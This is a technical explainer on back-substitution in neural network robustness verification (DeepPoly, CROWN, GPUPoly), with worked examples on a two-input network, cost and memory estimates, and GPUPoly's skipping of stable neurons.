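# The cost of back-substitution in neural network verification, and how it is reduced on GPUs

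## What back-substitution computes

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region, not just on a sample of test inputs. Many verifiers work by computing a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the region. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal et al., 2026) describes such methods as among the most successful approaches to verification at scale.

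Back-substitution makes these bounds tight enough to prove something. It starts from a neuron written as a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, replaces each of those with a linear bound over an earlier layer, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly, which computes the same kind of bound. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) describes GPUPoly, which runs the DeepPoly analysis on GPUs, and identifies back-substitution as the main bottleneck. α,β-CROWN, which builds on CROWN and still uses this computation, took first place in the 2026 edition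 of the annual verification competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### The question a verifier answers

A network is robust on the region around a correctly classified image if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most a small number ε.

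The region contains too many images to check one by one. Müller and colleagues give the example of an image with 3,072 pixel values and ε = 1/255, a change of one brightness level. Each value can go down one level, stay the same, or go up one level, so the region holds 3^3072 images. Their experiments use considerably larger values of ε.

A classifier computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. It therefore picks label k for every image in the region exactly when the score of k minus the score of j is positive for each of those images and every other label j. With ten labels there are nine such differences, and a verifier has to find a lower bound above zero for each.

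The bounds are sound, meaning that the true value always lies inside them, but they may be wider than the true range. A positive lower bound on the difference therefore proves that the network is robust, but a negative one is inconclusive because the bound may only be loose. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, call a method incomplete if it may answer "unknown" for a requirement that the network meets. Complete verifiers decide the question exactly, given enough time, and often run a fast incomplete method inside their search to discard cases.

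### Intervals and linear bounds

The networks in this analysis alternate between affine and ReLU layers. In an affine layer, each neuron is a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer plus a constant, the bias. Fully connected and convolutional layers are both affine. In a ReLU layer, each neuron takes one neuron h from the previous layer and outputs max(0, h). In this analysis, the values before and after the ReLU are separate neurons in separate layers.

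DeepPoly stores two kinds of bounds for every neuron. The concrete bounds are two numbers, l and u, with l ≤ neuron ≤ u for every input in the region. The linear bounds are a lower and an upper bound, each a weighted sum of earlier neurons plus a constant.

The cheapest way to obtain concrete bounds is interval analysis, a single forward pass through the network. For an affine neuron with weights w and bias b, the pass pairs each weight with whichever end of the incoming interval gives the extreme value:

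```
upper bound = b + sum of w·u over positive w + sum of w·l over negative w
lower bound = b + sum of w·l over positive w + sum of w·u over negative w
```

For a ReLU neuron, interval bound propagation applies the ReLU to both ends of the neuron's input interval. Its weakness is that it treats the neurons of a layer as if they could vary independently, although they all depend on the same inputs.

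Linear bounds retain that dependence. For an affine neuron they lose no precision, because the neuron is already a weighted sum and both bounds equal it. For a ReLU neuron r = max(0, h), the right linear bounds depend on the concrete bounds l and u of its input h.

If l ≥ 0, then h is never negative and r = h. If u ≤ 0, then h is never positive and r = 0. Either way the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range that h can take, so the linear bound coincides with the function and no approximation is necessary. A ReLU input with such bounds is a stable neuron. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. The ReLU then has its kink inside the range, no single line can match it, and the analysis encloses it between two lines:

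```
λ·h  ≤  max(0, h)  ≤  u·(h − l)/(u − l),      for any λ between 0 and 1
```

These two inequalities are the linear relaxation of the ReLU. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies on or above the graph because the ReLU is convex. The lower line holds because λ·h is at most 0 when h is negative and at most h when h is positive.

DeepPoly sets λ to 0 or 1, whichever encloses the smaller area. Both lower lines are valid, but Singh and colleagues keep only one per neuron because the number of bounds would otherwise grow exponentially. For example, a sum of p unstable ReLU outputs with positive weights would have 2^p lower bounds, one for each way of picking a line per neuron.

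The verifier classifies a neuron as stable or unstable from its computed bounds, which may be wider than the range of values the neuron actually takes. A neuron whose value never drops below 0.5 still counts as unstable if its computed interval is [−1, 4]. Wider bounds also make the approximation less precise for neurons that really are unstable. At h = 0 the upper line lies −u·l/(u − l) above the true value, which is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] and 2 for [−4, 4]. The precision of everything after a ReLU layer therefore depends on how tight the concrete bounds in front of that layer are.

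### A network with two inputs

A small network from the DeepPoly paper shows the whole procedure. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1]. An affine layer, a ReLU layer and a second affine layer follow:

```
h1 = x1 + x2        r1 = max(0, h1)        g1 = r1 + r2
h2 = x1 − x2        r2 = max(0, h2)        g2 = r1 − r2
```

Interval analysis bounds h1 and h2 to [−2, 2], so r1 and r2 lie in [0, 2], which puts g1 in [0, 4] and g2 in [−2, 2].

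The bound of 4 for g1 is too high, since the true maximum is 2. Reaching 4 would require r1 = 2 and r2 = 2 at the same input, but r1 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, and r2 reaches 2 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1. If h1 and h2 are both positive, g1 equals h1 + h2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, g1 equals that one, which is also at most 2.

Back-substitution recovers part of the difference. Both h1 and h2 are unstable with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line of each ReLU is 2·(h + 2)/4 = 0.5·h + 1. The two candidates for the lower line enclose equal areas here, and the analysis takes λ = 0, which gives r ≥ 0. The upper bound for g1 then develops as follows:

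```
g1  =  r1 + r2
    ≤  (0.5·h1 + 1) + (0.5·h2 + 1)  =  0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 + 2
    =  0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2  =  x1 + 2
    ≤  3
```

The first line is the neuron's definition. The next two lines are each one step of back-substitution, first from the ReLU outputs to the ReLU inputs, then from the ReLU inputs to the network inputs. Numbers replace variables only after both steps. Since x1 is at most 1, g1 is at most 3. For the lower bound, r1 ≥ 0 and r2 ≥ 0 give g1 ≥ 0.

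The bound improves from 4 to 3 only because x2 cancels in the third line. Substituting the concrete bounds h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2 one line earlier would still have given 4. Müller and colleagues describe a version of the algorithm that evaluates a candidate bound at every step, here 4, 4 and 3, and keeps the smallest. The final bound still exceeds the true maximum by 1 because of the relaxation. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, for example, both ReLU outputs equal 1 while both upper lines equal 1.5.

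For g2 = r1 − r2 the signs matter. A large r2 makes g2 small, so an upper bound on g2 needs the upper line of r1 and the lower line of r2, and a lower bound needs the reverse:

```
g2  ≤  (0.5·h1 + 1) − 0   =   0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1   ≤   2
g2  ≥  0 − (0.5·h2 + 1)   =  −0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1   ≥  −2
```

Interval analysis had already found the bounds [−2, 2], which cannot be tightened because the network outputs 2 at x1 = x2 = 1 and −2 at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

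| Neuron | Interval analysis | Back-substitution | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | [0, 4] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| g2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |

### The same computation with matrices

A verifier carries out this computation for a whole layer at once. It stores the coefficients in a matrix M(k), with one row for each neuron to be bounded and one column for each neuron of layer k, the layer it has reached so far. The constants go into a separate vector. A second matrix, F(k), holds the linear bounds of layer k, with each row expressing one neuron of layer k in terms of the neurons of layer k − 1.

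Substituting one set of bounds into the other means, for each pair of a bounded neuron i and a neuron j in layer k − 1, running through all neurons m of layer k, multiplying the coefficient of m in the bound for i by the coefficient of j in the bound for m, and adding up the products. That is a matrix multiplication:

```
M(k−1) = M(k) · F(k)
```

If layer k is affine, F(k) is simply its weight matrix. If layer k is a ReLU layer, F(k) is diagonal, because each output depends on one input only, and it comes in two versions, one with the slopes of the upper lines and one with the slopes of the lower lines. The sign of each coefficient in M(k) selects between them. Write M⁺ for the matrix M with its negative entries set to zero, and M⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. For upper bounds the step is then

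```
M(k−1) = M⁺(k) · F_upper(k) + M⁻(k) · F_lower(k)
```

and for lower bounds F_upper and F_lower change places. The intercepts of the lines, multiplied by the same coefficients, go into the vector of constants. Zhang and colleagues write the ReLU step as an entry-by-entry product with a matrix of selected slopes, which amounts to the same thing. In a worked example for a small convolutional network, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the selection by assuming non-negative weights in the second convolution. Lower bounds alone then suffice, and each step becomes a single product.

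In the two-input network, let the inputs be layer 0, h layer 1 and r layer 2. The upper bounds for g1 (first row) and g2 (second row) pass through these matrices:

```
M(2) = [ 1    1 ]      M(1) = [ 0.5  0.5 ]      M(0) = [ 1    0  ]
       [ 1   −1 ]             [ 0.5  0   ]             [ 0.5  0.5 ]

constants:  0, 0              2, 1                     2, 1
```

Because r2 has coefficient −1 in M(2), back-substitution uses its lower line, whose slope is 0, which puts a zero in the second row of M(1). Multiplying M(1) by the weight matrix of the first affine layer gives M(0), whose rows represent x1 + 2 and 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, as before.

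A row of M(0) can be turned into a number without a search. If the region consists of all inputs within ε of a centre x0 in every coordinate, the largest value of a linear bound is its value at x0 plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here the centre is (0, 0) and ε is 1, so the bound for g1 is 2 + 1 = 3 and the bound for g2 is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

The rows of M can be computed independently, because back-substitution for one neuron uses only bounds that the verifier has already stored for earlier layers. The verifier can therefore process all neurons of a layer in parallel, which suits a GPU.

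### Repetition for every layer that feeds a ReLU

The slopes and intercepts of a ReLU relaxation depend on l and u, the concrete bounds of the ReLU's input. In the example, the line 0.5·h1 + 1 was computed from the bounds [−2, 2] on h1. A verifier therefore cannot relax a ReLU layer until it has concrete bounds for the affine layer before it, and computing those bounds by back-substitution requires the relaxations of all earlier ReLU layers.

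This dependence determines the order of the computation. In the pseudocode of Le and colleagues, an outer loop moves forward through the network one affine layer at a time, and an inner loop goes from the current layer back to the input. Each backward pass runs twice, once for the upper bounds and once for the lower bounds. The pass for a late layer goes back through all the layers that earlier passes covered, with new coefficients each time, and because of this repetition the analysis takes a lot of computation on deep networks.

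The DeepPoly paper continues the example to show how the passes repeat and to answer the question about the label. A second ReLU layer computes s1 = max(0, g1) and s2 = max(0, g2), and the two output scores are y1 = s1 + s2 + 1 and y2 = s2. The pass for h1 and h2 needed no steps, since their definitions already refer to the inputs. The pass for g1 and g2 took two steps and gave the bounds g1 in [0, 3] and g2 in [−2, 2]. So g1 is stable and s1 = g1, while g2 is unstable and s2 lies between 0 and 0.5·g2 + 1. The pass for the outputs takes four steps and gives y1 in [1, 5.5] and y2 in [0, 2].

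These two intervals overlap, and on their own they allow y1 − y2 to be as low as −1. Back-substitution on the difference itself gives a tighter bound. In terms of the second ReLU layer, y1 − y2 = (s1 + s2 + 1) − s2. The uncertain term s2 cancels, leaving s1 + 1 = g1 + 1, which is at least 1, so the network outputs label 1 for every input in the region. A verifier can avoid a separate comparison layer by subtracting one output's weights from the other's in the last affine layer. Zhang and colleagues also note this improvement for CROWN.

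## Estimating time and memory before a run

The layer sizes determine how much arithmetic the repeated backward passes of a full DeepPoly analysis require, so a user can estimate it from the network's architecture before running the verifier.

### Deriving O(n²N³)

The affine layers are numbered 1 to n. N_0 is the number of network inputs, and N_k is the number of neurons in affine layer k. A ReLU layer has as many neurons as the affine layer before it, so it has no separate symbol.

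The pass for layer ℓ starts with that layer's weight matrix, which has N_ℓ rows and N_(ℓ−1) columns and needs no computation because the network already contains it. The pass then performs ℓ−1 matrix products, multiplying by the weight matrices of layers ℓ−1 down to 1. Before each product there is a ReLU step, which takes little compute. The product with the weights of layer k takes N_ℓ · N_k · N_(k−1) multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition each).

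If no layer has more than N neurons, each product takes at most N³ multiply-adds. The passes for layers 1 to n then need 0, 1, 2, …, n−1 products:

```
(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n−1)) · N³  =  n·(n−1)/2 · N³
```

Back-substitution takes O(n²N³) multiplications, ignoring constant factors and smaller terms. Müller and colleagues derive the same bound for GPUPoly. They drop the ReLU steps because each one multiplies each coefficient by one slope, which takes only N² multiplications per layer.

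The number of substitution steps grows with the square of the depth because back-substitution starts again at every layer. The pass for layer 5 could instead substitute the finished bounds of layer 4, which are already written in terms of the inputs. This would take much less computation and still give valid bounds, but they would usually be looser, because the verifier would have to choose the upper or lower bound of each layer-4 neuron as a whole, before terms from different neurons could cancel in the layers between layer 4 and the inputs.

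### What the DeepPoly and CROWN papers state

The DeepPoly paper (Singh et al.) gives O(n_max² · L) as the cost of bounding one neuron in a network of L layers with at most n_max neurons each. Multiplying by the number of neurons, which is at most n_max · L, gives O(n_max³ · L²) for the whole analysis, the same bound as above. A reader who takes the per-neuron formula for the cost of the whole analysis underestimates it by a factor of the number of neurons. If L counts ReLU layers as well as affine ones, L² is about four times as large, a constant factor that O notation omits.

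For CROWN, Zhang and colleagues give a time complexity of O(m²n³) for a network with m layers of n neurons and n outputs. Here n is the width, while in the GPUPoly paper n is the depth, so the two papers' formulas can't be compared directly. As in the derivation above, the pass that starts at layer k takes O(kn³), and summing over all layers gives the total. Zhang and colleagues compare the time for one pass, O(mn³), to forward propagation, which fits a forward pass on n inputs at once. A forward pass on a single input takes O(mn²). A conference poster by Müller and colleagues gives that order for interval analysis and O(L²N³) for DeepPoly.

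Assuming n outputs has little effect on the estimate. Most classifiers have far fewer outputs than hidden neurons, but almost all of the work is in the hidden layers.

### Six hidden layers of 500 neurons

The sum becomes easier to work with after a small rearrangement. N_k · N_(k−1) is the number of weights in layer k, so the pass for layer ℓ costs

```
(neurons in layer ℓ) × (weights in all affine layers before ℓ)
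```

For example, a fully connected network with 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs has 784 · 500 = 392,000 weights in its first affine layer and 250,000 in each of the next five. The count below is for one bound direction, such as upper bounds only.

| Layer to bound | Neurons | Weights in earlier layers | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden 2 | 500 | 392,000 | 196.0 million |
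| Hidden 3 | 500 | 642,000 | 321.0 million |
| Hidden 4 | 500 | 892,000 | 446.0 million |
| Hidden 5 | 500 | 1,142,000 | 571.0 million |
| Hidden 6 | 500 | 1,392,000 | 696.0 million |
| Output | 10 | 1,642,000 | 16.4 million |
| Total | | | 2,246.4 million |

The total is about 2.25 billion multiply-adds. Back-substitution from the output layer, which checks the label, accounts for 0.7% of it. The rest goes into bounds on hidden neurons, which the verifier uses only to relax the ReLUs.

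The ReLU steps add less than 0.2% to the count. The hidden layers need 15 of them, each on a matrix with 250,000 entries, for a total of 3.75 million multiplications.

### When the cost is quadratic in depth

With twelve hidden layers instead of six, the number of products between hidden layers rises from 10 to 55, and the number of products with the first weight matrix rises from 5 to 11. A product between hidden layers takes 125 million multiply-adds and one with the first weight matrix takes 196 million:

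```
 6 hidden layers:   10 · 125 million +  5 · 196 million  =  2,230 million
12 hidden layers:   55 · 125 million + 11 · 196 million  =  9,031 million
```

Doubling the depth from six to twelve raises the hidden-layer cost 4.05 times, close to the factor of four expected from quadratic growth. The closeness is partly a coincidence, because the number of products with hidden weight matrices rises 5.5 times, from 10 to 55, while the number with the first weight matrix rises only 2.2 times, from 5 to 11. With 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour image, each product with the first weight matrix takes 768 million multiply-adds, and these products make up most of the cost. Doubling the depth then raises the cost only 3.01 times. The ratio approaches four as the network gets deeper.

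The rule can fail badly when layers have unequal widths. Suppose the six extra layers have 50 neurons each and come after the six layers of 500. Each of their passes has only 50 rows, so the hidden-layer cost rises from 2,230 to 2,730 million, a factor of 1.22, although the depth has doubled. The order of the layers also matters. If the six narrow layers come before the six wide ones, the cost is only 1,479 million, less than for the six wide layers alone, because the 784 inputs then connect to 50 neurons instead of 500.

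The hidden-layer cost grows with the cube of the width only if the input grows in proportion to the hidden layers. Doubling the hidden layers of the six-layer network from 500 to 1,000 neurons raises this cost 6.2 times. It would rise eight times if the input size also doubled.

The rule also assumes that every neuron's bounds are back-substituted to the input. GPUPoly skips neurons already shown to be stable, so the work it does depends on how many neurons are unstable over the input region. If each pass stops after a fixed number of steps, the number of products grows in proportion to depth. It also grows in proportion to depth in CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden layers by interval analysis and runs back-substitution only from the output.

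For convolutional layers, N³ is a large overestimate because each neuron depends on only a small window of the previous layer. A layer of 65,536 neurons with 3 × 3 filters on 64 input channels has 576 incoming connections per neuron, or about 38 million in total. A dense layer between two layers of that size would have 4.3 billion. With "connections" in place of "weights", the rearranged formula gives an upper limit on the work for convolutions.

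### Why backpropagation is so much cheaper

Back-substitution resembles backpropagation, the method that computes gradients in training. Both go backwards through the layers and multiply by weight matrices, but people routinely train networks far too large for a full DeepPoly analysis.

Backpropagation starts from a single number, the loss, so the coefficient matrix M would have one row, which goes back through the network once. For the six-layer network, this takes one multiply-add per weight, or about 1.65 million in total. One direction of back-substitution takes roughly 1,360 times as many, because hidden layers 2 to 6 contribute 2,500 rows in total and each row passes through 892,000 weights on average.

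Müller and colleagues point out that backpropagation starts from a classifier's last layer, which is usually small, whereas DeepPoly has to start from every neuron in the intermediate layers. In convolutional and residual networks, those layers often contain orders of magnitude more neurons than the last one. Back-substitution also needs more memory, because it stores a number for each pair of a neuron being bounded and a neuron in the layer it has reached, while backpropagation stores about one number per neuron for each training image.

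The ReLU steps differ too. In backpropagation, the slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, depending on its input for the current image. In back-substitution, the slope also depends on the sign of the coefficient, so two rows of M can use different slopes for the same ReLU.

### Factors the count leaves out

The figure of 2.25 billion is for one direction, one region and plain arithmetic. The figure for a real run is larger by several constant factors, some of which also apply to memory.

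| Factor | Effect on time | Effect on coefficient memory |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower bounds | × 2 | × 2 |
| Sign selection at ReLU steps | below 1%, or × 2 if done carelessly | small |
| A candidate bound at every step | below 1% | none |
| Batch of B regions | × B | × B |
| Interval coefficients, to cover rounding errors | more than × 2 | × 2 |
| T repeated analyses | × T | none |

CROWN needs separate matrices for the two directions because the upper and lower lines of an unstable ReLU can have different slopes. Fast-Lin, which CROWN generalises, gives both lines the same slope, so it needs only one matrix. Comparing the two methods' running times therefore gives a rough measurement of the first factor. Zhang and colleagues write that CROWN takes less than twice as long as Fast-Lin, but in their timings for two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, it takes 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

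The number of full matrix products depends on how the verifier implements sign selection. A verifier can multiply each entry of M by the slope that the entry's sign selects, then multiply the result by the weight matrix once. If it merges each ReLU with the affine layer before it into one matrix of upper bounds and one of lower bounds, it needs two full products, one for M⁺ and one for M⁻.

Repeated analyses are easy to overlook when estimating time. Zhang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest ε at which they can still prove robustness. The ReLU slopes depend on ε, so each value they try requires a new analysis from the first layer.

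### Comparing the count with measured times

Zhang and colleagues timed CROWN on a single CPU core, about the simplest setting for testing the multiply-add count. Two of their networks classify CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 input values. One has seven layers of 1,024 neurons and the other has six layers of 2,048. If these layer numbers include the output layer, as in the paper's definition of an m-layer network, the count is about 27 billion multiply-adds for the first network and 103 billion for the second, a ratio of 3.8. The measured times were 17 to 22 seconds and 49 to 72 seconds, depending on how the experiment measured distance between images, which gives ratios between 3.0 and 3.3. The count predicts the increase fairly well but slightly overestimates it. The timings include the search over ε, which may have tried a different number of values for each network.

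The agreement is worse on a GPU. Müller and colleagues tested two networks, each with six hidden layers of 500 neurons. The network in the table above is for MNIST digits and has 784 inputs, and the other is for CIFAR-10.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds, one direction | 2.25 billion | 5.12 billion | 2.3 |
| DeepPoly on a CPU, median | 8.3 s | 15 s | 1.8 |
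| GPUPoly on a GPU, median | 9.06 ms | 8.04 ms | 0.9 |

The CPU version's running time roughly follows the operation count, but the GPU version took slightly less time on the network that needs more than twice the arithmetic. This is probably partly because GPUPoly skips stable neurons, whose number depends on the network and on ε, and ε differed between the two tests. Fixed overheads probably contribute too. Matrices with 500 rows are small for a GPU, so these overheads may make up much of the GPU version's nine milliseconds.

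The count is therefore more reliable for comparing large runs on the same machine than for predicting seconds from a processor's advertised speed.

### Memory for the coefficient matrix

Adding layers increases the running time but barely increases the memory needed for coefficients. The verifier back-substitutes from one layer at a time and stores only two coefficient matrices, the one for the layer it has reached and the one it is computing. Peak memory therefore depends on the size of the largest coefficient matrix, which is the largest product N_ℓ · N_k over all layers ℓ and earlier layers k.

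In the six-layer network this is 500 × 784 coefficients, or 1.6 MB in single precision, where each number takes 4 bytes. Image networks of ordinary size are very different. A convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 neurons. A dense coefficient matrix between two such layers takes

```
65,536 × 65,536 × 4 bytes  =  2^34 bytes  =  16 GiB
```

The GPU that Müller and colleagues used in 2021, an Nvidia Tesla V100, had 16 GB of memory, which one matrix for one direction would have filled. A step also needs the matrix it starts from, which doubles the requirement. The lower bounds double it again, and so do the interval coefficients, bringing the total to 128 GiB. The arithmetic would also be impractical, since a single dense product at this width takes 65,536³, or about 281 trillion, multiply-adds, some 125,000 times the whole count for the six-layer network.

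Müller and colleagues report that standard matrix-multiplication implementations ran out of memory on networks with around 170,000 neurons, and that a GPU implementation of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of their test networks.

The memory requirement grows with the square of the layer width, so it can exceed the capacity of even newer GPUs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes memory as the bottleneck of α,β-CROWN, because weight matrices and coefficient matrices have to fit on one accelerator. It gives the example of a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs, whose weights alone take about 4 GB. With a second hidden layer of the same width, the dense coefficient matrix between the two would take 256 GiB per direction.

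A dense estimate is an upper bound, and convolutional networks can need far less. In their 2026 paper on Scepter, a system that generates verifier code for a given network architecture, Singh and colleagues describe the bounds of a whole network as one tensor with a row and a column for every neuron. For ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons in their test, that tensor would take about 35 TB in single precision. Scepter stores only the blocks that can contain non-zero coefficients, and completes the DeepPoly analysis of this network on a GPU.

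### A procedure for any network

1. List the affine layers in order. For each one, write down its number of neurons and its number of connections. A dense layer has as many connections as weights. A convolutional layer has its number of neurons times the filter height, the filter width and the number of input channels.
2. Go down the list with a running total of the connections in all earlier layers. At each layer, multiply the number of neurons by that total, and add up the results. This is the full count for one direction.
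3. Adjust for work that the verifier will skip. If it leaves out stable neurons, count only the unstable ones in each layer. One pass of interval analysis gives an upper limit on their number, because its bounds are the wider ones. If the verifier stops each pass early, include only the connections of the layers that the pass goes through.
4. Multiply by two for the two directions, then by the batch size, by the number of repeated analyses, and by at least two if the verifier accounts for rounding errors.
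5. For memory, find the layer ℓ and the earlier layer k with the largest product N_ℓ · N_k. Multiply it by 4 bytes, by two for the directions, by two for the matrix under construction, by the batch size, and by two again for interval coefficients.
6. Divide the result by the GPU memory that remains after loading the network. If the quotient is above one, the verifier has to process the rows in at least that many groups. Grouping leaves the number of multiply-adds unchanged. For a convolutional network, check first whether the verifier stores dense matrices at all.
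7. Time the same verifier on a smaller network of the same type, trained in the same way, on the same GPU. Scale that time by the ratio of the two counts. The smaller network should still be large enough to keep the GPU busy, or the estimate will come out too high.

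## Skipping neurons whose ReLU is already settled

Almost all the computation goes into the concrete bounds on hidden neurons, which are used only to relax the ReLUs. For a stable neuron, the relaxation depends only on the sign of the input. A ReLU passes its input through unchanged whether the input lies in [0, 3] or [0, 300], so tightening the upper bound from 300 to 3 would not change the ReLU's linear bounds.

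GPUPoly, by Müller and colleagues, uses a rule called early termination, which stops back-substituting a neuron as soon as its concrete bounds show that it is stable. The original DeepPoly algorithm instead carries every ReLU input back to the network's inputs. GPUPoly decides for each neuron separately, whereas some other methods stop all neurons at a fixed depth.

Each row of the coefficient matrix takes the same amount of arithmetic in a dense product, so the saving is proportional to the number of rows skipped. If 50 neurons in each hidden layer are unstable in the network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 neurons, the work on hidden layers falls from 2,230 million to 223 million multiply-adds per direction. The pass from the output layer still takes 16 million.

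### The order of operations in GPUPoly

1. A forward interval analysis of the whole network gives every neuron its first concrete bounds.
2. The DeepPoly analysis then moves forward through the network. At each layer that feeds a ReLU, GPUPoly builds a smaller coefficient matrix that contains only the rows of unstable neurons, together with an array that records which neuron each row belongs to.
3. GPUPoly back-substitutes the smaller matrix. At regular points on the way it re-evaluates the concrete bounds of the remaining rows and removes the rows of neurons that have become stable.
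4. Using the array, it assigns the resulting bounds to the right neurons.
5. A new forward interval analysis updates the bounds of all later layers, and the DeepPoly analysis moves on to the next ReLU layer.

One interval pass takes about one multiply-add per weight and direction, or 1.6 million in the six-layer network. Even with a new pass after every layer, all the passes together take well below 1% of the multiply-adds that full back-substitution needs.

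Step 5 can settle more neurons before their own pass begins. Interval analysis loses precision at every layer, so starting it from the tight bounds of layer 4 gives narrower intervals for layer 5 than starting it from the image.

The checks in step 3 also take little computation. To evaluate a row at the current layer, GPUPoly multiplies each coefficient by one concrete bound and adds up the results. The next product with a dense weight matrix multiplies each coefficient by a whole row of weights, which has 500 entries between two hidden layers of this network. One bound is enough to settle a neuron, so if its lower bound is zero or more, its upper-bound row is unnecessary too.

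Interval analysis alone would miss many stable neurons. In the two-input example network, it gives the neuron r1 + r2 − 3.5 the interval [−3.5, 0.5], so the neuron counts as unstable. Back-substitution gives r1 + r2 an upper bound of 3, so the neuron is at most −0.5 and its ReLU always outputs zero.

In the worst case, no neuron becomes stable early and GPUPoly performs every back-substitution in full. Müller and colleagues expect the extra steps to take negligible time compared with the back-substitutions.

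### Removing rows in parallel

GPUPoly copies the unfinished rows into a new, smaller matrix, because marking a row as finished saves no work if the matrix product still includes it. On a CPU, a single loop could do this with a counter for the next free row. On a GPU, a separate thread handles each row and all threads run at the same time, so GPUPoly has to find each unfinished row's new position without going through the rows one by one.

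A prefix sum, which is a running total over a list, solves this. Each thread writes 1 if its row survives and 0 if it does not. The sum of the values above a row is the number of survivors above it, which is also the row's position in the new matrix. For six rows:

| Old row | Concrete bounds | Value | Sum of values above | New row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 3] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | [0, 4] | 0 | 1 | removed |
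| 2 | [−2, 2] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | [−5, −1] | 0 | 2 | removed |
| 4 | [2, 6] | 0 | 2 | removed |
| 5 | [−3, 1] | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Rows 0, 2 and 5 move to positions 0, 1 and 2, and the index array becomes [0, 2, 5]. After back-substitution, the bounds in new row 1 go to neuron 2. No two threads write to the same place, because the sum increases by one after every surviving row.

Threads can also compute the running total itself in parallel. In one standard method, every thread first adds the value one place above its own, then the value two places above, then four, and so on:

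```
values               1  0  1  0  0  1
after distance 1     1  1  1  1  0  1
after distance 2     1  1  2  2  1  2
after distance 4     1  1  2  2  2  3
```

Each number in the last line includes its row's own value. Subtracting that value gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, as in the table. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of rows, so a layer of 65,536 neurons needs 16 rounds.

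### The two-input network again

The interval bounds of g1 are [0, 4], so it is already stable. GPUPoly therefore removes its row and back-substitutes only g2, whose bounds stay at [−2, 2].

The full analysis found the tighter interval [0, 3] for g1, but the ReLU's linear bound is s1 = g1 in both cases, so the proof about the label does not change. The upper bound for y1 is also the same. Substituting s1 = g1 and s2 ≤ 0.5·g2 + 1, then continuing back to the inputs, gives x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5.

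### Whether the result equals that of full DeepPoly

Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly guarantees the same result as the original algorithm. They argue that it visits the ReLU layers in network order, so every back-substitution uses the best possible linear bounds of the earlier neurons. This argument covers only the linear bounds. The concrete bounds of skipped neurons stay wider, such as 4 instead of 3 for g1, and the effect depends on where a verifier inserts concrete bounds into an expression.

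*Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) defines DeepPoly so that back-substitution continues until only input neurons remain and inserts concrete bounds only for those neurons. Under this definition, later calculations never use the width of a stable neuron's interval. Skipping stable neurons therefore gives identical results as long as the analyses with and without skipping classify the same neurons as stable.

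Interval analysis can show that a neuron is stable when full back-substitution does not, and skipping is then more precise at that neuron. Suppose a ReLU has input h in [−1, 2] and output r. DeepPoly uses the lower bound r ≥ h because it gives the relaxation with the smaller area. For a neuron defined as r + 0.5, back-substitution to the input then gives a lower bound of −0.5, so the full analysis treats the neuron as unstable. Interval analysis uses r ≥ 0 and gets a lower bound of 0.5, so GPUPoly treats the neuron as stable and handles its ReLU exactly.

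The situation changes when the algorithm keeps the best candidate bound from all steps. PolyZ, specified in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), also uses an intermediate bound. For each affine neuron, it keeps the better of the fully back-substituted bound and a bound computed directly from the previous layer's concrete bounds.

Adding two neurons to the example network shows how the skipped interval can then matter. Let g3 = r1 − r2 + 0.5, with ReLU output s3, and let a later neuron be t = s1 − s3. The bounds of g3 are [−1.5, 2.5], so the lower line for its ReLU is s3 ≥ g3. The upper bound for t develops as follows:

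| Expression for the upper bound of t | Candidate with g1 ≤ 3 | Candidate with g1 ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|
| s1 − s3 | 3 | 4 |
| g1 − g3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 2·r2 − 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| h2 + 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| x1 − x2 + 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The full analysis keeps an upper bound of 3 on t, and the skipping analysis keeps 3.5. Both are valid, since the true maximum of t is 2. If the definition of t included an extra constant of −3.25, the neuron would be stable in the full analysis but unstable in the skipping one, which would then have to relax its ReLU. If the bounds were evaluated only at the input, both analyses would give 3.5.

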